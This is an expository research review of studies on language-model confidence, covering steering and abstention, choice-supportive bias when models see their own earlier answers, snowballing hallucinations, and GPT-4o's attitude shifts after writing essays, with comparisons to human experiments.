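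Kumaran again used steering, here to test whether stated confidence affects abstention. The test used the direction that separated high from low stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with token-probability confidence. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this direction increased abstention. Steering it towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. This suggests that whatever is specific to stated confidence can influence the choice to abstain. However, steering along the direction specific to token probabilities also changed abstention, so the effect is not unique to stated confidence. Kumaran did not run this test on Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

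The studies here that examined activations share a lead author at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemma. Their conclusions would be more secure if other groups got the same results by steering other models.

### Reading the overconfidence studies again

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy exists whatever the confidence figures measure, and it can mislead anyone who takes them literally. The abstention experiments bear on why the gap exists. A model that states high confidence may have overestimated its chance of being right. Alternatively, it may have information about its likely errors that is not reflected in the figure, or the figure may partly reflect a readiness to stand by the answer. Experiments that collect only stated confidence, including most of the comparisons between people and chatbots, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

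Kumaran's results do not explain why stated confidence is too high on average, because adding 10 points to every confidence rating would leave all his AUROCs unchanged. Either a readiness to commit or training that discourages expressions of doubt could raise the average. His results are more relevant to claims about what models can judge. When stated confidence barely separates right from wrong answers, token probabilities or repeated sampling may still do so, and researchers should check them before concluding that the model has no useful signal.

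People's confidence also reflects more than an estimate of correctness. Kumaran points to theories in which people construct their confidence after making a choice, partly from cues such as how easily the answer came to mind. Confidence also predicts whether people will later change their minds, and people adjust how carefully they respond after a choice they were unsure of. But he notes that human studies have not usually tested whether the same ratings predict a later decision better than they predict correctness. People who act on their ratings would show some of this difference too, for the reason given in the worked example. A comparable human experiment would ask people to answer, rate each answer, and later decide which answers to submit. People have no token probabilities to subtract, but in a visual task, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, the experimenter sets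 the strength of the evidence and could use that instead.

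## Sticking with an answer the model can see

A person or language model may stand by an answer because the evidence for it is strong, or simply because they gave it before. Psychologists use the term "choice-supportive bias" when people favour an option because they chose it. Researchers also use the term when a language model becomes more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, when the answer appears in its context as its own.

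### The bias in people

Much of the human research concerns memory. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, asked 80 students to make five choices, such as between two cars or two roommates, where every option had both good and bad features. Two days later, the students received a list of features and had to say which option each had belonged to, or whether it was new. They credited more of the good features to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected. Fifty students misremembered at least one of their choices, and in those cases they favoured the option they wrongly thought they had picked.

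A second experiment tested whether believing they had chosen an option was enough to bias people's memory of it. A week after 61 other students made their choices, the researchers gave them a form with one option in each pair circled and told them they had picked it. For two of the four choices in the analysis, this was false. The analysis kept the 48 students who gave reasons for the choices they had not made and expressed no doubt about them. On a scale where 0 means no preference, their memories favoured the circled option by 0.47 after true reminders and by 0.50 after false ones. They also credited the circled option with good features that had appeared in neither description. Closer attention to the preferred option while choosing cannot explain these results, so at least part of the bias arises when people recall their choices.

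People can remember an option too favourably even when someone else chose it for them. Benney and Henkel (2006) assigned options to some of their participants. Those who believed the option had been chosen in their best interest, based on their personality profile, remembered it too favourably, while those who believed the assignment was random did not. The bias may therefore come from people expecting a considered choice to pick the better option. According to a review, *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, every study that looked for this kind of misattribution found it.

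A choice can also affect a judgment that follows within seconds. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007), in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*, showed six people a field of moving dots for one second. In each display, 3%, 6% or 12% of the dots moved together, in a direction within 22 degrees of a reference mark, and the rest moved at random. Participants reported whether the shared motion was clockwise or anticlockwise of the mark, and on about 30% of trials they then set a line to show its exact direction. They set the line too far from the mark, on the side they had just chosen. The error was largest when the motion was weak or close to the mark, which also made the first decision hardest.

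Jazayeri and Movshon attributed the error to how the brain weights signals from nerve cells, rather than to attachment to the choice. Cells that respond best to directions some way to either side of the mark are the most useful for telling the two sides apart, so the brain should give them the most weight. The same weighting would push a later estimate of direction away from the mark. In a follow-up, two other people judged whether the dots were moving towards the mark or in the opposite direction, which calls for a different weighting. Their estimates did not shift away from the mark.

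Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, explained the same data by commitment. In their account, a person who has decided between two possibilities then reasons as if the rejected one were impossible. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the dots are moving to the right of the mark. If they are, her best estimate is 8 degrees to the right, and if they are not, it is 4 degrees to the left. Weighing both possibilities gives

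0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4 degrees to the right

Once she has decided on "right", she drops the second term and answers 8. Her estimates become less accurate on average, but they never contradict her decision, and she no longer has to keep track of the possibility she rejected.

Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, found the same outward shift when people judged the tilt of a set of lines. In one experiment, a cue that was always right showed participants the side before the lines appeared, so they did not judge it themselves. Their estimates shifted about as much as when they had decided for themselves. This fits the idea that people treat their own judgment as an established fact. However, the shift alone does not show loyalty to one's own choice, because reliable information from another source produces it too.

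### Telling the bias from its neighbours

Three other tendencies could make a model keep an earlier answer. Confirmation bias is giving more weight to information that agrees with one's view than to equally good information that disagrees. Anchoring is a pull towards a figure or answer that one has seen, whoever produced it. Copying is repeating the earlier answer without reconsidering the question.

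These explanations lead to different predictions. Confirmation bias requires new information, so it cannot raise confidence when there is none. A model that only copied its earlier answer would keep it even if it was obviously wrong. Anchoring should be as strong for another respondent's answer as for the model's own. A choice-supportive bias should raise confidence without new information, still allow the model to correct obvious mistakes, and be weaker when the answer is someone else's.

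### The two-turn experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, designed an experiment around these differences. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a smaller relative of the Gemma models in the steering experiments. The detailed figures here come from the 2025 preprint. The abstract of the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva et al., 2026) reports the same main findings.

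The model first answered a question about a city's latitude, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at (a) 16.8 or (b) 25.3. The researchers made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true value, which they expected to result in about 75% correct answers. The model had to reply with a single letter in fixed wording and gave no reasoning.

A second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply. In the "shown" condition, the reply contained the letter that the model had chosen. In the "hidden" condition, the researchers replaced the letter with "xx" and told the model so. The prompt also described an adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data, and gave its accuracy as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy. It either agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its own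 answer replaced by "xx", which left the model with no advice. The prompt then gave the model the option to change its answer.

Two ways of displaying the first answer, three types of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each, giving 72,000 final answers.

The researchers did not ask the model how confident it was. They took its confidence from the token probabilities of the letters "a" and "b", using the temperature scaling described earlier, with a constant of 3.3. With two options, this comes to

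confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / 3.3))

where d is the model's raw score for the chosen letter minus its score for the other one. An unscaled probability of 99% corresponds to a d of about 4.6. Dividing by 3.3 gives 1.4, and the confidence falls to 80%. The constant came from 40,000 other latitude questions, of which the model got 75.6% right. After scaling, its confidence on those questions had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88, so it separated right from wrong answers well but was still some way from perfect calibration.

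The researchers calculated this figure again after the second prompt for the option the model had picked first, even if it had since switched. A rise therefore means the model became more confident in its original answer.

Researchers cannot run the same test on people, because people remember the answer and confidence rating they gave, and the experimenter cannot erase that memory before asking again. Henkel and Mather could give their students a false memory of a choice, and Luu and Stocker could skip the choice, but neither team could compare a person's judgment with and without the memory of an answer that person had actually given. With a language model, the experimenter can remove the earlier answer by editing the text of the conversation.

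### What a visible answer does

Across all types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 13.1% of questions when its first answer was visible and on 32.5% when it was hidden. A change in the hidden condition means only that the two answers differed, since the model had no access to the first.

These averages combine trials with opposing advice, agreeing advice and no advice. When the advice opposed its first answer, the model changed that answer in 39.2% of trials if the answer was visible and 85.0% if it was hidden. With agreeing advice or no advice, it never changed an answer it could see. When the answer was hidden, agreeing advice also led to almost no changes, so the overall average implies that the model changed about 12% of its answers when it had no advice.

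The condition without advice gives the cleanest comparison because the model receives no new information about the city, so its confidence in its first answer should stay the same. When that answer was hidden, confidence differed by only 0.001 on average. When it was visible, confidence rose by 0.210, or 21 percentage points. This rise could not reflect a gain in accuracy because the model's answers were the same as before.

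This rise in confidence is better evidence of a bias than the number of changed answers. The researchers ran the models at a sampling temperature of 1, so the program picked each letter with its unscaled probability. A model that gives one option 60% and the other 40% will therefore contradict itself fairly often if it answers the same question twice, even though its assessment hasn't changed. Repeating the first answer removes these random reversals and does no harm if that answer was the more probable option. But random sampling sometimes picks the less probable letter. A model that weighed the question afresh would correct some of those answers, but Gemma 3 12B never changed its answer in 12,000 trials with a visible answer and no advice.

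When advice opposed the model's earlier answer, its final confidence was closer to the ideal if it could see that answer than if the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it, which partly offset the model's overreaction to the advice.

### Copying and the pull of nearby text

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model had simply copied the letter, using a task it could do perfectly, which was picking the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers. In some trials, they replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one and presented it as the model's own. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer. It must have processed the question again, since it could not otherwise have treated right and wrong answers so differently.

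The result rules out blind copying but not a weaker tendency to repeat a visible answer. Suppose that seeing an answer adds 3 points to the raw score of its letter. If the correct option on an even-number question would otherwise lead by 8 points, it still leads by 5 when the planted answer is wrong, and the model corrects the mistake 99% of the time. On a latitude question where the two options would otherwise have equal scores, the same 3 points would make the model repeat the visible answer 95% of the time. The same tendency could therefore produce many corrections on an easy task and almost none on a hard one. The model also kept the planted wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, on a task it always got right by itself, although the fictitious adviser may have supported the mistake in some of those trials.

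Models may instead give more weight to text in their context than to knowledge from their training. On the latitude questions, the first answer was in the context, but the facts needed to check it were not. To test this explanation, Kumaran and colleagues put a list of 400 invented cities, named with four-letter strings, and their latitudes in the prompt. The model got 76.0% of these questions right, about as many as before. It changed its answer on 17.2% of them when its first answer was visible and on 33.2% when it was hidden.

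The 16-point gap is not much smaller than the original 19. The preprint's main text reports no significant difference in the size of the bias, but a caption in the supplement describes the bias with invented cities as significantly lower. Either way, most of the effect remained when the evidence and the answer were both in the context. However, the model might still have relied on the answer because it was easier to use. The answer was right beside the new request, while the relevant latitude was one entry among 400.

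Neither control tests whether the answer has to be the model's own for the effect to occur. Another control attributed the visible answer to a different model, and the effect disappeared. This is the main evidence that the effect is not ordinary anchoring.

### Other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, using 500 questions per condition for most of them and 150 for OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4o got 93% of the original latitude questions right. The researchers made the task harder for the two OpenAI models by moving the wrong option to within 6.25% of the true latitude. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 77.9% and o1-preview's to 78.2%.

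| Model | Drop in changes of mind when the answer was shown | Changed after opposing advice: hidden, shown | Excess confidence without advice: hidden, shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0%, 39.2% | 0.001, 0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8%, 39.2% | −0.079, 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9%, 83.8% | −0.154, 0.136 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8%, 36.2% | Not available |

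All four models changed their answers less often when they could see them, but GPT-4o's pattern differed from the others. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and only 0.7% of its visible ones. When given opposing advice, it changed most of its answers whether or not it could see them.

The last column shows that the hidden condition was a less neutral baseline for the larger Gemma model and GPT-4o, which both lost confidence in their first answers despite receiving no information. The prompt's wording, "Your original answer has been replaced by xx", may have suggested that something was wrong with the original answer. Selection may also play a part, because the first figure is for the option that came out ahead in one particular prompt, and a different prompt will tend to favour that option a little less. Comparing the shown and hidden conditions therefore overstates how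 far a visible answer raised these models' confidence above its starting level. Confidence still rose by about 14 points in both models when the answer was shown.

The fifth model, a DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters, scored close to chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers gave it a different task. It had to decide which of two five-digit numbers is divisible by 8, and it got 74.2% right. But it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2% of trials) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and the adviser's accuracy made no significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues therefore did not analyse the model further. They plotted its changes of mind with visible and hidden answers, but did not discuss whether seeing its answer made it more consistent. So the evidence for the bias covers four models from two companies, Google and OpenAI.

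The effect extends beyond questions about latitudes. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B questions from SimpleQA with four options each, and fitted an equation that predicted its final confidence from its first confidence, the advice and whether it could see its answer. Seeing its answer added about 1.4 to the log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in that answer. This would raise a confidence of 75% to 92%. Without refitting, the equation also closely predicted the model's behaviour on multiple-choice school mathematics problems.

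### Whether the bias is irrational

Kumaran and colleagues describe the model's tendency to stick with its own answer as irrational. Whether it is irrational depends on what information the answer provides that the model could not work out again.

An earlier answer can be valuable evidence. Suppose an accountant spent an hour on a calculation and then lost her notes, keeping only the result. She knows that her careful calculations are right 90% of the time. A quick look at the problem now suggests a different result, and such first impressions are right 60% of the time. If there are only two possible results and the errors are independent, the odds in favour of the old one are

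(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6 to 1

or about 86%. She should keep her old result, because it sums up work that she can no longer see. People in the moving-dots experiments were in a similar position, though less extremely. The dots had disappeared by the time they gave their estimate, and Luu and Stocker's model assumes that the memory of them had begun to fade. A decision taken while the picture was fresh may preserve some of what was lost.

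Gemma's situation was different. Its first answer was one letter, produced without written reasoning, and the question that led to it was still in the context. The letter depended on just two things, the probabilities that the model calculated from the question and the random draw that picked a letter. The draw has nothing to do with the city's latitude. For a model that can calculate the same probabilities again, therefore,

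P(answer is right | question and letter) = P(answer is right | question)

and seeing the letter should leave confidence unchanged.

Seeing its first answer could justify some increase in the model's confidence, but hardly one of 21 points. The model may not be able to repeat its calculation exactly, and the second prompt is longer and contains distracting talk of another model, so the first answer might be based on better processing of the question. But for an answer that starts at 75%, a 21-point increase means going from odds of 3 to 1 to odds of 24 to 1, which would require the letter to count as independent evidence with an accuracy of 89%. Gemma was right about 76% of the time, and its first answer was far from independent of its second assessment. Its average confidence also held steady when the letter was hidden, so there was no general loss of information that the letter could restore.

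There is less reason to call o1-preview irrational, because the second prompt showed this reasoning model its earlier answer but not its working. The answer letter could therefore have summarised reasoning that the model could no longer see. o1-preview showed the largest drop in changes of mind, which fits this reading, though a stronger bias could also explain it. The researchers could not measure o1-preview's confidence, so it is hard to say whether it trusted its earlier answers more than they deserved. A better test would vary how much reasoning went into the first answer. A model that used its answers as evidence should change them less often when they took more reasoning to reach.

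The preprint's discussion suggests a milder interpretation, that the model treats a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it. This rule could suit most conversations, where an assistant's earlier replies have usually been more reliable than a guess. But when the answer is a letter drawn from probabilities that the model can calculate again, the rule makes it count the same evidence twice. The experiment does not distinguish this misuse of a generally sensible rule from a drive to be consistent.

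### Errors that build on earlier errors

In the two-turn experiment, the first and second answers come in separate turns, but a model can also see its own earlier words within a single reply. If it starts with a wrong answer, the explanation that follows has to continue from that answer.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one false claim. For example, a model might say that 221 is a prime number and then claim that 13 does not divide it, although 13 × 17 is 221. When the models were asked to judge their false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

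Those figures suggest that the models knew enough to avoid most of the false claims. They could reject these claims when shown them separately, but made them when supporting an answer they had already given. GPT-4's higher figure means that it could recognise a larger share of its mistakes, not that it made more of them. The figures are weaker evidence if the models also often reject true claims when asked to check them, since a model that rejected every claim would recognise all of its mistakes.

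Zhang and colleagues describe the models as over-committing to early mistakes, but the mechanism could be simpler. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such errors to associations that a model has learned between pieces of text. A false premise or a repeated wrong answer in the context makes a further false statement more likely, much as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely to follow. The association would work the same way if a user had written the premise. Snowballing errors are therefore weaker evidence of a model's attachment to its own answer than the two-turn results, in which the bias disappeared when the researchers credited the answer to another model.

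A more recent paper measured how errors cluster in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, checking their factual claims one after another. It compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often one follows a supported claim:

relative risk = P(next unsupported | this one unsupported) / P(next unsupported | this one supported)

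A value of 1 would mean that errors do not cluster. The relative risk rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger.

We would expect errors to cluster even if no error caused another, because a model makes many unsupported claims in a row about a topic it doesn't know and few about one it knows well. The paper therefore repeated the calculation using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which suggests that the model knew at least part of the topic. The relative risk was lower but still rose with size, from 1.08 to 1.71, and every confidence interval excluded 1. If anything, this restriction is strict, because removing answers whose claims were all supported or all unsupported would push the ratio below 1 if errors occurred independently.

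The increase with size is compatible with larger models being more reliable overall, because a ratio can grow when its denominator shrinks. Suppose a small model makes an unsupported claim 60% of the time after an unsupported one and 50% of the time after a supported one, a ratio of 1.2. A larger model with rates of 30% and 12% has a ratio of 2.5, although it makes fewer errors in both situations. Its higher relative risk means that its errors are more concentrated after earlier unsupported claims.

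Restricting the comparison to mixed answers doesn't remove every difference in difficulty either. A model may have learned about a scientist's discoveries but not her childhood, and its errors will then cluster in the sentences about her childhood. To show that one error causes the next, an experimenter would have to plant a false claim in some answers and a true one in others, at the same point and on the same subject, and compare what the model writes afterwards.

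The results so far come from 2023 chat models and fairly small open models, so they don't show how far the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 build on their own errors. Writing out the working first should help, since the model doesn't start with an answer that it then has to defend. But the model can also see its own working, so an early false step could lead to others. Michael and colleagues found that the final answer tends to follow the written reasoning, whether or not it is sound, which suggests this may happen. An experiment could insert the same false step into a reasoning model's own working and into the user's question, and compare how often the model corrects it in each place.

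## Whether it matters whose answer it is

When a model keeps an answer it can see, it might be favouring any visible answer, only answers labelled as its own, or only answers it actually produced. Each possibility can be tested by comparing two conditions. The term "choice-supportive bias" suggests that the model's own choice matters, but most experiments have varied only the label.

| If the model favours | it should respond differently to |
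|---|---|
| any answer in view | an answer credited to someone else, and no answer at all |
| an answer labelled as its own | the same answer, credited to the model or to someone else |
| an answer it produced | two equally plausible answers, both credited to the model, when it produced only one of them |

For a short answer, the outcome of the last comparison is predictable. Suppose Gemma 3 12B rates two latitudes, (a) and (b), as equally likely, and the program draws (a). An experimenter who plants (a) in a fresh conversation creates exactly the same text. The model calculates its next answer from that text alone, so

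P(final answer | text with a drawn "a") = P(final answer | text with a planted "a")

Producing an answer therefore cannot make a difference by itself. It can matter indirectly, because models mostly produce answers that they rate as probable, and they are more likely to keep those answers when they check them. In the even-number test, for example, Gemma changed planted answers far more often than its own, but the planted answers were also wrong, which may explain the difference. A long answer could also contain some of the model's usual wording, and a planted answer would lack any working that the program had kept in the context for a real one.

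People can remember making a choice, so for them, having actually made it could matter in itself. But Henkel and Mather's students favoured an option if they merely believed they had chosen it.

### Crediting the answer to another model

Kumaran and colleagues ran a version of their two-turn latitude experiment in which the second prompt attributed Gemma's first answer to another language model of similar size. The first answer was again either visible or hidden. Gemma's final answer differed from its first on 33.2% of questions when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. When the prompt had attributed the answer to Gemma, the figures were 13.1% and 32.5%.

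This is good evidence that Gemma does not favour every answer it can see. The supplement lists changes only to the user's second message, so the letter seems to have stayed in the model's turn. If it did, one sentence from the user was enough to cancel the effect of the letter being there.

However, the new prompt didn't only change whose answer it was. It also included a statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt gave no information about Gemma's accuracy. If "unknown" is taken to mean that any accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the other model would be right half the time on average on a question with two options, so its answer should change nothing. Gemma's behaviour fits that reading as well as it fits indifference to other models' answers.

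Another possible assumption is that a model of similar size would be about as accurate as Gemma, at roughly 76%. The other model's answer would then have been useful evidence, as long as the two models did not make all the same mistakes. Gemma's own answer was nearly worthless as evidence because Gemma could work it out again. On this assumption, an ideal reasoner would give more weight to the other model's answer, but Gemma gave more weight to its own.

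Two more conditions would separate the effect of ownership from that of reliability. One would attribute the answer to Gemma and list Gemma's accuracy as unknown. The other would attribute it to another model and list that model's accuracy as 76%. If the effect followed the stated accuracy, it would reflect trust in a source, whichever model that was.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. The effect of labelling an answer as the model's own does not establish this, because the label also indicates what kind of text the model is continuing. In training conversations, an assistant probably seldom contradicts an answer it has just given unless someone objects. A model that had learned this pattern would repeat answers labelled as its own even without a drive for self-consistency. An experimenter could test this by giving the model a conversation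 between two invented people and asking it to continue as one of them. If the bias is a learned pattern, the model should also stick to that person's earlier answers.

### The same answer in the model's turn or the user's

Chat models receive conversations in a chat template, which marks where each user turn and model turn begins. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this template to change who appeared to have answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placing an answer either in the model's turn or in the user's message. They measured the model's confidence in the answer in three ways: p(true), a stated percentage, and a seven-level scale from "very low" to "very high".

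The researchers did this with all four options of every question, so three in four of the answers were wrong, and at least three in four were not the one the model would have picked. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the label mostly on answers the model did not choose.

The six models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, one smaller and one larger from each. On all three measures, all six were more confident in answers placed in their own turn. The difference ranged from 1.5 percentage points for the larger Llama model's stated percentages to 46 points for the larger Qwen model on the verbal scale. The table gives averages over the six models.

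| Measure | Extra confidence in the model's turn | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE, no chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(true) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.272 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.549 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.453 |

These calibration errors (ECE) cover all four options, not only the one a model prefers, so they are not comparable with most of the ECE figures given earlier.

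Since exactly one of the four options is right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% in each option. The models were therefore far too confident in both cases, and putting the options in the model's turn accounts for only part of the excess.

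Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, and report that this improves calibration by up to 26%. The 26% is a drop of 0.26 in ECE on the verbal scale, which roughly halves the error. But three in four answers were wrong and confidence was so high that almost anything that lowered it would have improved calibration, so this does not show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

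In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it picked, and these models picked the right one on 58% to 83% of the questions. Lowering their confidence would then help less and could overcorrect. The researchers partly addressed this by having each model judge a single answer on three sets of questions without listed options, including school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. Averaged over the models, confidence was 7 to 20 points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, and ECE was 0.06 to 0.18 higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tested on the MMLU questions, was 8 to 22 points more confident in answers placed in its own turn.

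A gap between the two positions could mean that models have inflated confidence in their own answers or reduced confidence in the user's. The last column of the table gives a rough baseline, because it shows results for the same instruction-tuned models reading plain text with no turns. On all three measures, the error there is closer to the error for the model's turn than for the user's. This suggests that moving an answer into the user's message lowers confidence more than putting it in the model's turn raises it. The "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe may therefore be largely reduced confidence in users' answers. This is only weak evidence, because removing the chat format can affect a model's confidence in other ways.

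When the answer was in the model's turn, the researchers asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, but when it was in the user's message, they asked about "the answer". Using "the answer" in both positions would isolate the effect of the turn. The user's message also presented the answer as part of the question and did not say that the user believed it. The result therefore shows little about how a model responds to a user's opinion, although the paper contrasts it with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users.

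Ownership also explains less of these models' miscalibration than training does. In a separate test, the researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities of the four answer letters, and the models saw no earlier answer. The average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the instruction-tuned models without the chat format, and 0.220 with it. Instruction tuning accounted for about five-sixths of the total increase in ECE, though it also raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The researchers did not give the base models conversations with turns, so the study does not show whether the preference for answers in the model's own turn exists before instruction tuning.

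### Judging an option that has already been chosen

The answers in these experiments were right or wrong, whereas human research on choice-supportive bias usually concerns preferences, where neither option is correct. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted that research for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

Their first experiment followed Henkel and Mather's memory test. Seventeen models made five choices, each between two options, and then assigned a list of features to the options. The original descriptions were still in the context, so the models didn't have to remember them and any mistake was a misreading. Most models assigned the good features of their chosen options more accurately than those of the rejected ones.

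The GPT models showed the same pattern with bad features. For example, a model might wrongly attribute the other car's rattle to the car it chose, which makes its choice look worse. For these models, the result looks more like a general tendency to attribute features to the chosen option than a defence of the choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant bias, and larger models within a family generally showed less bias than smaller ones.

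In the second experiment, which did not depend on recall, one agent (a model given a role in a larger task) chose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral features. An evaluation agent then received the descriptions and the decision, and interpreted the neutral features. GPT-4o scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). The researchers ran this 50 times for each of 19 models, shuffling the features between candidates each time. Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral features unfavourably, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably.

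Zhuang and colleagues then changed "was chosen" in the prompt to "was chosen by you". They also gave the test to 284 people, nearly all of whom had a degree or were studying for one.

| Respondent | Chosen option | Rejected option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| Model told "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 | 5.8 |
| People | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.3 |

The researchers interpret the increase as an effect of perceived control. According to their methods section, the evaluation agent had not made the choice, so "by you" was false and worked only as a label, but their results section describes one agent both choosing and evaluating. About two-thirds of the larger gap was present without the label. A model may take someone's choice of a candidate as a sign that the candidate is better, as people seem to do when they believe that somebody else chose an option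 in their interest.

The paper tests the gap between chosen and rejected options separately for each wording, and does not report a test of whether the wording changed the gap. It gives standard errors of 2.09 and 0.62 for the chosen option's two mean scores. The standard error of a mean of 50 scores between −5 and 5 cannot exceed about 0.7, so these are probably standard deviations. If they are, the rise from 2.30 to 3.50 is about four times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance.

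Zhuang and colleagues conclude that many of the models were less biased than well-educated people. The comparison favours the models, because the people evaluated their own choices while the models were told only that an option "was chosen". Wording closer to the people's situation produced a gap of 5.8, larger than the people's. But people may have chosen a candidate partly because they already liked some of the neutral features. One participant praised a feature of his chosen option by saying that results matter more than process. If he already held that view, his liking for the feature could have been one reason he chose the option.

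Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the same group, ran the memory test on newer models in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*. The models were more accurate about the good features of chosen options than about those of rejected ones, by 32 points in GPT-4o-mini, 12 in GPT-4o, 7 in Qwen3-235B and 6 in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then trained the models on 2,500 further examples, some of which asked them to evaluate the same feature twice, once in a chosen option and once in a rejected one. After that, no model had a gap of more than 7 points in either direction. The bias in these models seems to depend on a learned association between being chosen and being good, which a modest amount of training can weaken.

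### Essays written by choice or on command

Choosing can also change what people believe. In experiments on "induced compliance", a researcher gets people to argue for a position they do not hold and then measures their attitude towards it. People often move towards that position, and they move more, or only move, if they think they chose freely to argue for it.

The usual procedure gives people a feeling of choice while making sure that nearly all of them comply. In the experiment reported in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, students agreed to help with a supposed university survey. They were then told in writing that enough participants had already argued against a proposal, and were invited to "freely write an essay" in favour of it, which they all did.

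The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. Someone ordered to write the essay can blame the order, but someone who wrote it freely can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the position has some merit. Self-perception theory, a rival account that doesn't rely on discomfort, holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would, and that behaviour under orders is poor evidence of an attitude.

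Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a version of this procedure. In the first of two studies, it wrote 50 positive and 50 negative essays about Vladimir Putin, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could choose which kind to write, but that one kind would be more useful. They then introduced the next task as unrelated, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, including ones for his overall leadership and his effect on Russia.

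The ratings moved towards the view expressed in the essay. The researchers report the change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It was 2.16 between positive and control essays, 1.80 between negative and control essays, and 3.78 between positive and negative essays.

These values are far larger than those in human experiments, and Lehr and colleagues present them as larger effects. But d also depends on how much respondents differ. Suppose an essay moves ratings by one point on a seven-point scale. Then d is 0.67 among people whose opinions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but 3.3 among repeated runs of one model with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Runs of GPT-4o use the same trained model and so probably differ less than people do, which makes d a poor way to compare GPT-4o with people.

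In the second study's 900 runs, the prompt either offered GPT-4o a free choice of essay, as before, or ordered it to write a particular one. Average ratings of Putin, in standard deviations from the overall mean, were as follows.

| Essay | On command | By choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Positive minus negative | 1.76 | 2.32 |

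Offering GPT-4o a choice increased the shift by about a third, and the increase was significant for both positive and negative essays. Measured against the control essays, the increase was 0.29 for positive essays and 0.27 for negative ones. The raw increase is smaller for negative essays because the choice wording also raised ratings after control essays by about 0.1. Lehr and colleagues take this sensitivity to choice as a sign that GPT-4o has "a functional analog of humanlike selfhood", but they leave open how closely the process resembles the human one.

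However, three-quarters of the shift also appeared when GPT-4o was told which essay to write, a situation in which people usually change little. Lehr and colleagues suggest that favourable text in the context makes further favourable text more likely, whatever the reason for writing it, but they argue that this cannot explain the extra shift when GPT-4o had a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written more persuasive essays when given a choice, they had Claude 3.5 rate the essays on four variables covering their quality and their attitude to Putin. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the result, although the ratings could have missed differences that affected GPT-4o.

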